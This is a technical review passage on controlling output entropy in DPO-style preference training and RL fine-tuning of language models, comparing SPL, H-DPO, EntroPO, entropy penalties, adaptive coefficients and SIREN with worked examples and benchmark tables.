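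$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives the best model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

The rest follows the derivation of DPO. Solving for the reward gives $r = \alpha\log\pi^* - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between two rewards. The loss is then

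$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)\right], \qquad s_i = \alpha\log\pi(y_i \mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

A developer only has to change one coefficient in an existing DPO trainer. Omura and colleagues write the entropy weight as $\alpha\beta$, so their $\alpha$ equals SPL's $\alpha/\beta$. Below, $T$ denotes this ratio for both methods. Ordinary DPO has $T = 1$. Raising $T$ favours more entropy, and lowering it favours less.

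The entropy in this objective is that of whole responses, whereas Shi and colleagues measured token entropy. It equals the expected sum of the full-vocabulary token entropies along a response, so a model that averages 2 bits per token over 200 tokens has a response entropy of 400 bits. The bonus rewards entropy equally at positions where many words would do and at positions where only one is right. A model can also increase the bonus by writing longer answers.

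A model can have more entropy than the exact RLHF solution only if it has lower reward or a larger KL divergence. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy among models whose reward is at least that of the RLHF solution and whose KL divergence is no larger. The answer has the same form as SPL's optimum with $T$ above 1, and the paper proves that its entropy is at least as high as the RLHF solution's. But if the RLHF solution is exact, no other model can meet both conditions, because it would do at least as well on the RLHF objective, which has only one maximiser.

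### An 80/20 preference

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the effect with a population in which 80% prefer one response and 20% the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference that fits this split is $\log 4$. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the best model favours the majority's choice by odds of $4^{1/\alpha}$ to 1. The table gives the results for $\beta = 0.1$.

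| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | Ratio $T$ | Odds for the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 4.9 million to 1 |
| 0.10 (DPO) | 1 | 1.05 million to 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 297,000 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 4 to 1 |

DPO's optimum turns a four-to-one preference into near certainty. The model gives each response as often as people prefer it, which Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation, only at $\alpha = 1$. At the ratio of 1.1 used in their best-known experiment, the minority's choice has a probability of about three in a million.

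Slocum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to synonyms and suggest that DPO would use one of two equally acceptable words nearly all the time, but their formula does not quite imply this. If people split 50/50, the reward difference is zero and DPO keeps the reference model's odds. A 55/45 split becomes odds of 7.4 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the model would use the less popular word about 12% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, also a common setting, the odds would be about 500 million to 1.

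Whether proportional representation is desirable depends on why people disagree. If the 20% have different values or tastes, a model that never gives their answer misrepresents the population. If they clicked the wrong button, a model with $\alpha = 1$ would give the worse answer a fifth of the time, whereas DPO would in effect take a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may explain why quality fell at high ratios. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their two training datasets, and much of that disagreement may be noise.

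The calculation also assumes that the dataset records both opinions. Most preference datasets contain each pair once, with one label, so the recorded preference is 100 to 0. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the odds grow, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The model can reach the 4-to-1 result only if it generalises across many similar pairs with conflicting labels.

### Sequence-level and token-level temperature

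The optimal SPL model is the optimal DPO model with every response's probability raised to the power $1/T$ and then rescaled. This is temperature scaling applied to whole responses, which is why Slocum and colleagues call $T$ a global temperature. Ordinary temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales at every position.

The two can give very different results. Suppose a response starts with A (probability 0.8) or B (0.2). After A, the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 and 70 poor ones have 0.01 each. After B, there is only one continuation.

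| Response | Original | Token-level, $t = 2$ | Sequence-level, $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best continuation | 0.240 | 0.048 | 0.068 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.062 |
| A, all 70 poor continuations together | 0.560 | 0.618 | 0.870 |

Token-level temperature reverses the order of the two best responses because it penalises any response that passes through a position with many alternatives. Sequence-level temperature never changes the order of responses, which Slocum and colleagues count as an important advantage because the best response remains the most likely. But the most likely response can still be rare. In this example, the poor continuations have 87% of the probability under sequence-level temperature and 62% under token-level temperature. Preserving the order does not guarantee better samples, so the case for SPL depends on what happens in training.

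### Variety, hard problems and calibration

For their chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained adapters on Mistral-7B-Instruct with HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. They kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and varied $T$ from 1 to 11. They compared these models with one DPO model sampled at token temperatures up to 1.5. They also sampled the DPO model at higher temperatures using top-k, top-p and min-p, which discard unlikely tokens. Min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

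They measured diversity over 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, using the distance between text embeddings and two ratings by GPT-4o mini. They measured quality by win rate on Arena-Hard, a reward model's score, and closeness to the reference model. Pairing each diversity measure with each quality measure gives nine trade-off curves. SPL beat plain temperature sampling on all nine, but on three of them it did not beat every truncated sampling method.

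One prompt asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a family member. The DPO model often reused the same doctor's name and relationship. At a token temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words. SPL at $T = 2$ gave a similar increase in variety with much less damage to the text.

Variety can also help when a developer samples many answers and can check them. The group trained a different Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and drew 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. A GSM8K problem counted as hard if another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve it, and as easy if it needed four or fewer. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution.

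| Problems and number of samples | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, $T = 1.1$ | SPL, $T = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard GSM8K, 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Hard GSM8K, 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| Medium GSM8K, 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| Easy GSM8K, 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| Hard MATH, 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

On hard GSM8K problems, 128 samples from SPL solved almost 10 percentage points more than 128 from DPO. This can happen even though SPL is no better with a single sample. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, it succeeds at least once in $N$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With 128 attempts, raising $p$ from 0.1% to 0.5% on a hard problem lifts the chance of success from 12% to 47%, while lowering $p$ from 40% to 30% on an easy one leaves it near 100%. Variety therefore helps on problems where the model's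 most likely approach fails, provided there is a way to identify the correct answer.

The gain is fragile, though. When $T$ rose from 1.1 to 1.2, SPL's score on hard GSM8K problems fell from well above DPO's to well below it, while its score on hard MATH problems improved. The hard problems are only some of the 200, and if they were a third, a percentage near 50 would have a standard error of about 6 points. With min-p sampling added to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K and SPL on hard MATH. Plain DPO was also best on medium problems, and on easy ones a single SPL answer was right about 10 points less often.

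Third, a higher ratio improved calibration, with similar accuracy. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, DPO made the Mistral model more overconfident than it had been after SFT. Models trained with a high enough ratio were better calibrated than the SFT model. Slocum and colleagues measured calibration on the single token that names the chosen option, where token-level temperature also works well.

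### Lowering the ratio

Omura and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that the KL penalty can keep a distribution too broad. They fitted a single bell curve to a reference distribution with two peaks. The curve with the lowest KL divergence covered both peaks and put much of its probability in the valley between them. With $T = 0.6$, the best curve covered only one peak. A language model that spreads its probability like the first curve might combine two good approaches into a bad answer.

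They then trained the Zephyr version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.01$ and three random seeds per setting. The table gives average scores with standard errors. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Entropy is the average negative log-probability per token of answers sampled from the whole vocabulary at temperature 1.

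| Ratio $T$ | Entropy | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1.323 | 26.40 ± 1.76 | 28.77 ± 0.45 | 31.83 ± 0.17 | 59.63 ± 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 1.223 | 27.77 ± 1.39 | 30.70 ± 0.39 | 32.37 ± 0.03 | 60.17 ± 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.113 | 28.83 ± 2.32 | 29.63 ± 0.45 | 32.30 ± 0.17 | 60.93 ± 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.977 | 28.66 ± 1.23 | 27.77 ± 0.67 | 31.93 ± 0.19 | 59.90 ± 0.59 |

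A ratio of 0.9 cut entropy by 16% and raised every score. The GSM8K gain of 2.4 points is weak evidence on its own because it is smaller than its standard error of 2.9. The HumanEval gain at a ratio of 0.95 is clearer, at about three standard errors, but at a ratio of 0.8 the score fell below DPO's. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, gained a point on IFEval at $T = 0.9$, but its HumanEval score dropped from 2.73 to 0.57. These effects are small, but they are evidence against treating every fall in entropy as a sign of over-optimisation.

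Entropy rose to 1.483 at a ratio of 1.1 and to 1.718 at 1.2. Every change in the ratio over this range moved entropy in the intended direction.

### How far the two papers conflict

SPL improved some results by raising the ratio, and H-DPO improved others by lowering it. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two groups sampled. The GSM8K and HumanEval scores in the H-DPO table come from single answers at temperature 0.1, which nearly always yields the model's most likely tokens. These scores measure whether the model's top answer is right, so variety can hardly improve them. Slocum and colleagues found their gain with many samples at temperature 1.

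Omura and colleagues also drew 200 answers per problem at different temperatures. On GSM8K, ordinary DPO usually solved the most problems at a temperature of 0.5. With a ratio of $T = 0.8$ and many samples, the best temperature was 1, because training had already sharpened the distribution and sharpening it again during sampling did not help. Lower ratios beat DPO on GSM8K, but on HumanEval with more than 100 samples the best ratio was 1.1, which agrees with Slocum and colleagues. Omura and colleagues suggest this is because programming tasks have many valid solutions, while a maths problem has one answer and demands precision.

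The GSM8K results are also compatible for easy and medium problems, where Slocum and colleagues found that DPO beat higher ratios. They did not test a ratio below 1, and Omura and colleagues did not separate problems by difficulty. The results still conflict somewhat when many samples are drawn. In the SPL experiment, the gain on hard problems was more than twice the loss on medium ones, so a test with equal numbers of each would have favoured the higher ratio.

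The starting points also differ. With $\beta = 0.01$, the 80/20 preference gives optimal odds of $4^{100}$ to 1, far more extreme than in SPL's setting. Slocum and colleagues tried this value and found that raising it to 0.1 substantially improved problem-solving. An experiment to settle the matter would have to vary the ratio, $\beta$ and the sampling temperature together on the same problems.

### What the offline loss controls

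The objective that SPL and H-DPO start from contains the entropy of the model's own responses. The loss they train with contains only the log-probabilities of two recorded responses. With the margin $\Delta$ defined as before, the quantity inside the sigmoid is

$$u = \beta\left[T\Delta + (T-1)R\right]$$

Here $R$ is the preferred response's log-probability under the reference model minus the rejected response's. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, $R$ is zero and the loss is DPO with $\beta$ replaced by $\alpha$. For $\beta = 0.1$, DPO needs a margin of 22 to bring $u$ to 2.2, where the model predicts the recorded preference with 90% confidence. An $\alpha/\beta$ ratio of 1.1 lowers the required margin to 20, a ratio of 2 lowers it to 11, and a ratio of 0.9 raises it to 24.4.

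The second term matters when the reference model favours one response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that DPO subtracts the reference log-probabilities so that a response is not rewarded for having been likely already. A ratio above 1 restores some of this reward. Suppose the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 1, so that $R = -50$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $T = 2$, training on this pair starts at $u = -5$ instead of 0, and $\sigma(-u)$, which scales the gradient, is 0.99 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter instead, $\sigma(-u)$ is 0.007 and the pair has almost no influence. A high ratio therefore concentrates training on pairs whose preferred response is longer, and a developer who uses one should check whether answers are getting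 longer.

For any single pair, the gradient still points in the same direction as in DPO, so changing the ratio does not prevent likelihood displacement. The loss also does not depend on how broadly the model spreads probability over other responses. For example, two models that both give the preferred response a probability of 0.04 and the rejected one 0.01 have the same loss at every value of $T$. This holds even if one model spreads the remaining 0.95 evenly over 95 other responses, for an entropy of 6.6 bits, and the other puts it all on one other response, for an entropy of 0.3 bits.

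Entropy followed the ratio closely in the H-DPO runs, plausibly through an indirect effect. The lower the ratio, the larger the margin at which the gradient on each pair fades, so training pushes down rejected responses for longer, which leaves more time for squeezing. If this is right, the entropy that a given ratio produces will depend on the data, the learning rate and the length of the run.

As a control, Omura and colleagues trained ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.009$, which gives the trained model's log-probabilities the same coefficient as H-DPO with $T = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The two losses differ only by $0.001R$ inside the sigmoid, or 0.1 when $R$ is 100. Yet the control scored 25.13 on GSM8K and 26.37 on HumanEval, more than 3 points below H-DPO on each. Omura and colleagues conclude that adjusting $\beta$ cannot replace adjusting the ratio. A gap this large is surprising given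 how little the losses differ, and variation between runs may account for part of it. Comparing the entropy of the two models would help separate these explanations.

SPL's stability at high ratios gives another reason to doubt that training reaches the theoretical optimum. Suppose responses are 100 tokens long, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and the optimal DPO model gives tokens in sensible text an average log-probability of −1 and random tokens −20. If there are about $e^{100}$ sensible responses, each has a log-probability of about −100. Each of the roughly $e^{1037}$ random strings has a log-probability of about −2,000, so their combined probability is a negligible $e^{-963}$. The exact optimum at $T = 11$ raises every probability to the power $1/11$, which changes the totals, before rescaling, to $e^{91}$ for sensible text and $e^{855}$ for random strings. A model at that optimum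 would write gibberish almost every time. Slocum and colleagues report that their models never produced mostly nonsense, even at very high ratios. The trained models must therefore have stayed far from the optimum, probably because no training pair pushed them towards random strings. This makes SPL safer to use than its objective implies, but the objective does not reliably predict how much entropy the developer will get.

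To hold entropy at a chosen level, a developer would have to measure it during training and include the measurement in the loss.

### Coding agents that make several attempts

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, extended the same loss to agents that repair software over many turns by searching files, editing code and running commands. Their method, EntroPO, sums the log-probabilities of the agent's actions over all turns and leaves out the computer's replies. The derivation assumes that the same action in the same state always produces the same reply. They set the entropy weight to 0.11 and the cross-entropy weight to 0.1, which gives $T = 1.1$, the same value as in SPL's best result on hard GSM8K.

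Each training pair contained one attempt that passed a project's tests and one that failed. The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and the table gives the percentage resolved. For the last column, the agent made 16 attempts at each issue, and a separate procedure chose one using regression tests, a verifier model and the number of steps.

| Model | Original | SFT | EntroPO | EntroPO, 16 attempts |
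|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 57.5 |

The effect of the entropy bonus is clearest when EntroPO is compared with multi-turn DPO without the bonus. Most of this table is of little use for that, because the improvement over SFT also includes the benefit of preference training, and the last column adds the benefit of choosing among attempts. In Yu and colleagues' plot for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, EntroPO scores above multi-turn DPO with a single attempt, and the gap widens as the number of attempts grows, as one would expect if the attempts had become more varied.

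They also measured variety by running ten attempts at each issue with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and comparing the model's internal states at the end of each attempt. The average similarity was 0.913 after multi-turn DPO and 0.864 after EntroPO, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. This supports the claim that attempts differed more after EntroPO, although internal states can differ even when the repair strategies are the same. Raising the sampling temperature did not have the same benefit. In a related method without the bonus, performance did not improve at any temperature from 0.5 to 1.8 and declined above 0.9, because random errors in commands and edits are damaging.

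That related method was KTO, which learns from attempts labelled individually as good or bad instead of in pairs. EntroPO also has a KTO version, which resolved slightly more issues with the 30-billion-parameter model, 51.6% with one attempt and 59.4% with sixteen. Its formula includes an entropy, but only in a reference point that the trainer treats as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. As in the DPO version, the ratio acts only by changing the relative weight of the reference model.

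Performance was similar over a reasonable range of ratios but fell when the ratio was very large. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, and the formula for $u$ may explain how these arise in the DPO version. Attempts can run to thousands of tokens, so $R$ can easily be in the hundreds. With $\beta = 0.1$, $T = 2$ and $R = 200$, training starts at $u = 20$, where the gradient is almost zero.

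Yu and colleagues also argue that the bonus promotes variety specifically among correct solutions, but it flattens the reference model's distribution everywhere, including among wrong solutions. If two solutions have the same reward and the reference model makes one 100 times as likely as the other, then at the theoretical optimum a ratio of 1.1 reduces that factor to 66, while DPO leaves it at 100. This holds whether both solutions are correct or both are wrong, because the objective separates correct solutions from wrong ones only through the reward.

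*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly. They point out that pairs of one success and one failure don't specify how to divide probability among several successes. Their method returns an agent to an intermediate state, collects alternative actions there, and records which lead to success. It keeps the DPO loss for pairs of a success and a failure, and adds pairs of two successes with a finite target for the odds between them. With the default setting, if the reference model favours one successful action by 4 to 1, the target is 2 to 1, and training pushes the odds back if they overshoot in either direction.

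With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method had the highest task success and the widest range of successful strategies among the methods compared, on two game-like environments and a simulated online shop. It requires a task that can be restarted from the middle and checked automatically, and its targets cover only the alternatives the developer has collected.

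## How can a penalty hold token entropy or top-k mass near a target?

A trainer can keep a model's next-token distributions from becoming too narrow or too diffuse by measuring their entropy or top-k mass at each step and adding a penalty to the loss when the measurement leaves a chosen range. Slocum et al. and Omura et al. used a loss that contains no such measurement. No known experiment adds a token-entropy or top-k mass penalty to DPO, but several groups have tested closely related methods in reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems.

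### Two floors and their gradients

Let $H$ be the token entropy and $M$ the top-k mass, both averaged over the positions the developer measures. The simplest penalty sets a floor under each:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + c_H \max(0,\; H_0 - H) + c_M \max(0,\; M_0 - M)$$

The entropy penalty is zero when entropy is at or above its floor $H_0$ and grows in proportion to the shortfall when entropy is below it. The mass penalty works the same way with the floor $M_0$. The coefficients $c_H$ and $c_M$ set the strength of each penalty, and setting either one to zero turns off its penalty.

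The gradients with respect to the logits show what each penalty does at a single position. For entropy over the whole vocabulary, with natural logarithms,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

and for top-k mass

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i\,(1-M) & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the top } k \\ -p_i\,M & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both follow from the softmax function, in which raising one token's logit takes probability from all the others in proportion to what they have.

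A step that raises entropy lowers the logit of every token whose probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises the logits of the rest. If one token has a probability of 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50 nats (0.72 bits), so the threshold $e^{-H}$ is 0.61. A step of size 1 lowers the leading token's logit by 0.37 and raises each of the others by 0.04.

This push fades when one token has nearly all the probability. With two tokens, it peaks at 0.22 when the leading token has a probability of about 0.8, then falls to 0.05 at 0.99 and 0.007 at 0.999. Dropout and sharpness-aware minimisation have the same weakness. An entropy floor can therefore prevent a collapse more easily than reverse one, so a developer should switch it on early in training.

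The mass penalty moves probability from the tail to the top k tokens, but most of it goes to the token that is already most probable. Suppose the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and 300 others share the remaining 0.3. A gradient step of size 1 raises the top three logits by 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. The top-3 mass rises from 0.70 to 0.72, but the top-3 entropy falls from 1.38 to 1.35 bits. On its own, a mass floor can therefore slightly worsen the over-prioritisation of a single token.

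### How unlikely tokens can satisfy an entropy floor

Entropy over the whole vocabulary is a misleading target, because a model can raise it by giving small amounts of probability to a very large number of useless tokens. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability moves evenly onto $N$ tokens that had almost none, the entropy in bits changes from $H$ to

$$H' = (1-\varepsilon)H - \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\log_2 N$$

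Suppose a model gives one token all the probability, so that $H = 0$, and then moves 10% of it onto 100,000 unlikely tokens. The entropy rises by 2.1 bits, which satisfies a 2-bit floor. The model still writes the over-prioritised token 90% of the time and junk the rest of the time, so a 200-token answer would contain about 20 junk tokens. Spreading the same 10% over nine good alternatives would add only 0.8 bits, so the penalty favours junk tokens over good ones.

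The gradient formula suggests that training might not take this route. In the example with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.01, a token with a probability of one in a million would get a push of only 0.00001, compared with 0.04 for each plausible alternative. But a network cannot set each logit separately. If its final internal state shrinks, all the differences between logits shrink too, and the whole tail of the distribution rises.

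Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with an ordinary entropy bonus. A coefficient of 0.001 did little to stop entropy from falling early in training. With 0.005, entropy exploded at step 40. In the model's answer to a competition problem, the distribution for the first token had become almost uniform, with meaningless tokens near the top. The rest of the answer was largely meaningless too, and entropy was high at nearly every position, whereas in the original model it was high only at a few, such as words that start a new reasoning step. They suggest that one bad token makes the next prediction more uncertain, so errors build up over a long answer.

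### Restricting the tokens and positions

The simplest fix is to compute entropy over only the top k tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to $q_i = p_i/M$. The gradient becomes zero for all other tokens and $-q_i(\log q_i + H_k)$ for the top k, where $H_k$ is their entropy. In the example with 100,000 junk tokens, the top-10 entropy stays close to zero, so the model would still fall below the floor.

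Some probability can still leak into the tail. Suppose the top ten tokens hold 95% of the probability, with 91% of that on the leading token and 1% on each of the other nine. A step of size 1 on the top-10 entropy raises it from 0.72 to 0.97 bits, but the top-10 mass falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The step mainly lowers the leading token's logit, and the softmax spreads the freed probability over all the other tokens, including the tail. A penalty for letting the mass fall below a minimum would oppose this, which is a good reason to use the two penalties together.

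Even together, the two floors limit how many tokens can receive the probability, but not how suitable those tokens are. For example, if one token has 90% of the probability and nine unsuitable tokens share the rest equally, the top-10 entropy is 0.8 bits and the top-10 mass is 1.

Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, instead uses the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, so the set is large where many words would do and small where few would. This can prevent the penalty from correcting over-prioritised tokens. If the threshold is 0.9 and one token has a probability of 0.91, the set contains only that token. Its rescaled entropy is then zero whatever the logits are, so the gradient is zero too. A fixed k of ten always includes alternatives whose probability the penalty can raise, though at a position with one right answer those alternatives are wrong.

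SIREN also restricts the count to positions whose entropy is among the highest in the response, on the grounds that these are where the reasoning can branch. This keeps the bonus away from positions where low entropy is appropriate, but it also skips any position where one token has come to dominate. A developer worried about over-prioritised tokens would do better to select the positions where entropy has fallen most compared with the reference model.

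Restricting the tokens can also save memory. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, computing entropy exactly requires storing every logit. For 64 responses of 300 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 2.9 billion numbers, or 11.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Top-10 entropy needs only ten logits per position once the software has found them. Top-10 mass also needs the sum over the vocabulary, which DPO already computes to get its log-probabilities.

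### Adjusting the strength during training

A fixed coefficient has to suit every stage of training, although the pressure on entropy changes as the model learns. The alternative is to fix the target and let the coefficient vary. The trainer raises the coefficient when measured entropy is below target and lowers it when entropy is above:

$$c \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; c + \kappa\,(H_{\text{target}} - H)\right)$$

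Here $\kappa$ is the step size. With a target of 1.0 bit, a measured entropy of 0.7 bits, a step size of 0.1 and a current coefficient of 0.02, the new coefficient is $0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.05$. The coefficient rises when entropy is below the target and falls when it is above, and it stops changing only when the model meets the target or the coefficient reaches zero. Soft actor-critic, a 2018 reinforcement learning algorithm often used for robot control, adjusts its entropy weight on the same principle.

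The main difficulty is that entropy responds late to changes in the coefficient. Suppose entropy stays at 0.7 bits for five updates while the coefficient climbs from 0.02 to 0.17. If entropy then overshoots to 1.2 bits, each update lowers the coefficient by only 0.02, so the coefficient needs seven or eight updates to return to 0.02. During those updates a plain bonus would keep pushing entropy up, whereas a hinge penalty would switch off as soon as entropy passed the floor. Capping the coefficient also helps.

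Noise in the entropy measurement also moves the coefficient. If average entropy varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, a batch of 32 responses gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.05 bits. With a step size of 0.1, that error typically moves the coefficient by 0.005 per update, a quarter of its starting value in the example. Averaging over several batches or using a smaller step size reduces the noise but slows the controller's response.

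He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, change the coefficient of the entropy bonus by 0.005 at every training step, however close entropy is to the target of 0.2, and apply the bonus only while entropy is at or below that target. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, changes the coefficient in proportion to how far entropy is outside a target band, and leaves it unchanged while entropy is inside the band. In one of Shen's two main setups, the band ran from 0.15 to 0.24, the step size was 0.002, and the coefficient was kept between 0.0006 and 0.009. An entropy of 0.10 would raise the coefficient by 0.0001, a fiftieth of He and colleagues' fixed change.

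The formula that He and colleagues print also has no lower limit on the coefficient, which could cause problems for anyone who copies it. The coefficient starts at zero and falls by 0.005 at every step on which entropy is above target, so after 100 such steps it would be −0.5. If entropy then dropped below the target, the term would push it down further. He and colleagues define the coefficient as never negative, so their software presumably stops it at zero.

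### Why fixed coefficients fail in reinforcement learning

The wider interest in controlling entropy owes much to Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period. Across the runs, the validation score $R$ followed the curve

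$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. The curve implies that models trade entropy for performance and reach a ceiling of $b - a$ when none is left.

Their explanation follows from the entropy gradient above. Because the average of $\log p_i$ under the model's own distribution is $-H$, a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits changes entropy by

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_i,\; \Delta z_i)$$

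Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, and rises when it raises those of unlikely tokens. In reinforcement learning, the likely tokens are mostly the ones that earn rewards, so the covariance is usually positive. The formula also applies to squeezing in DPO. In the earlier four-token example, where the most likely token got the largest boost, entropy fell from 1.03 to 0.73 bits.

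Cui and colleagues found the ordinary entropy bonus ineffective. According to Jiang and colleagues, a small coefficient in those experiments had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. Shen adds that validation accuracy hardly differed between coefficients. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same dilemma in choosing a coefficient.

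In the clearest demonstration, He and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter maths model partway through its training and tried five fixed coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.01. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At the other four values, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner for larger coefficients. Yet in a preliminary experiment, 0.005 had preserved entropy better than 0.001 and done better on the test problems. In another pair of runs, they kept the coefficient at 0.001 and changed only the set of maths problems. Entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

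Adaptive control dealt with part of this problem. He et al. tested it on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, taking four gradient steps on each batch of sampled answers, which made entropy collapse quickly. With a target of 0.2, entropy no longer collapsed and test performance improved. A single step below the target raises the coefficient to 0.005, which had destroyed the model when held constant, so the method's safety probably depends on switching the bonus off when entropy is above the target.

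But entropy remained unstable in that test. He et al. suspect that their bonus, which covers the whole vocabulary, raised the probability of unintended tokens. They advise against using the method with many gradient steps per batch, but found it acceptable with one or two.

It is also unclear whether the controller is needed when entropy already falls slowly. With one gradient step per batch and no entropy control, the same DeepSeek model scored 69.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 53.3% on the 2025 AIME and 50.5% on a set of coding problems. The released 7-billion-parameter model, trained with adaptive control, scored 70.2%, 54.6% and 47.6%. The two recipes differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the scores show little sign of a large benefit from the controller.

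Cui and colleagues used no entropy bonus and acted only on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small share of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. On seven maths benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. Neither method sets a target for entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends Clip-Cov but warns that it does not hold entropy at a fixed level or prevent every collapse.

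### Tests of restricted and targeted entropy

SIREN combines its choice of tokens and positions with a target. It penalises the squared difference between the measured entropy and an anchor $H_a$, which is the entropy over the same kinds of tokens and positions at the start of training:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = (H - H_a)^2$$

This penalty also pushes entropy down when it rises too high, which a floor does not do. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it on five maths benchmarks. The table gives average scores in per cent. For the majority vote, the model answers each problem 8 or 32 times and submits its most frequent answer.

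| Training | Majority vote | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| KL-Cov | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| Full SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without restricting tokens | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without restricting positions | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| SIREN without the anchor | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Anchor only | 52.3 | 43.6 |

The anchor was the most important component. Without it, entropy rose too high even with a coefficient of 0.0001 and the bonus limited to the selected tokens and positions, so restricting the bonus does not remove the need for a target. The anchor alone gave better majority-vote results than the anchor plus just one of the restrictions, so the two restrictions seem to help only when used together. This odd pattern could partly reflect variation between runs.

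Much of the improvement comes from very few problems. The two AIME sets have 30 problems each, and by majority vote the model trained with SIREN solved five more of the 60 than the model trained with the ordinary bonus. Those five account for about 60% of SIREN's lead in the five-benchmark average. On the larger MATH-500 set, the lead was 0.8 points. SIREN also gave the best majority-vote scores on two other models, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, by 2.4 and 2.8 points.

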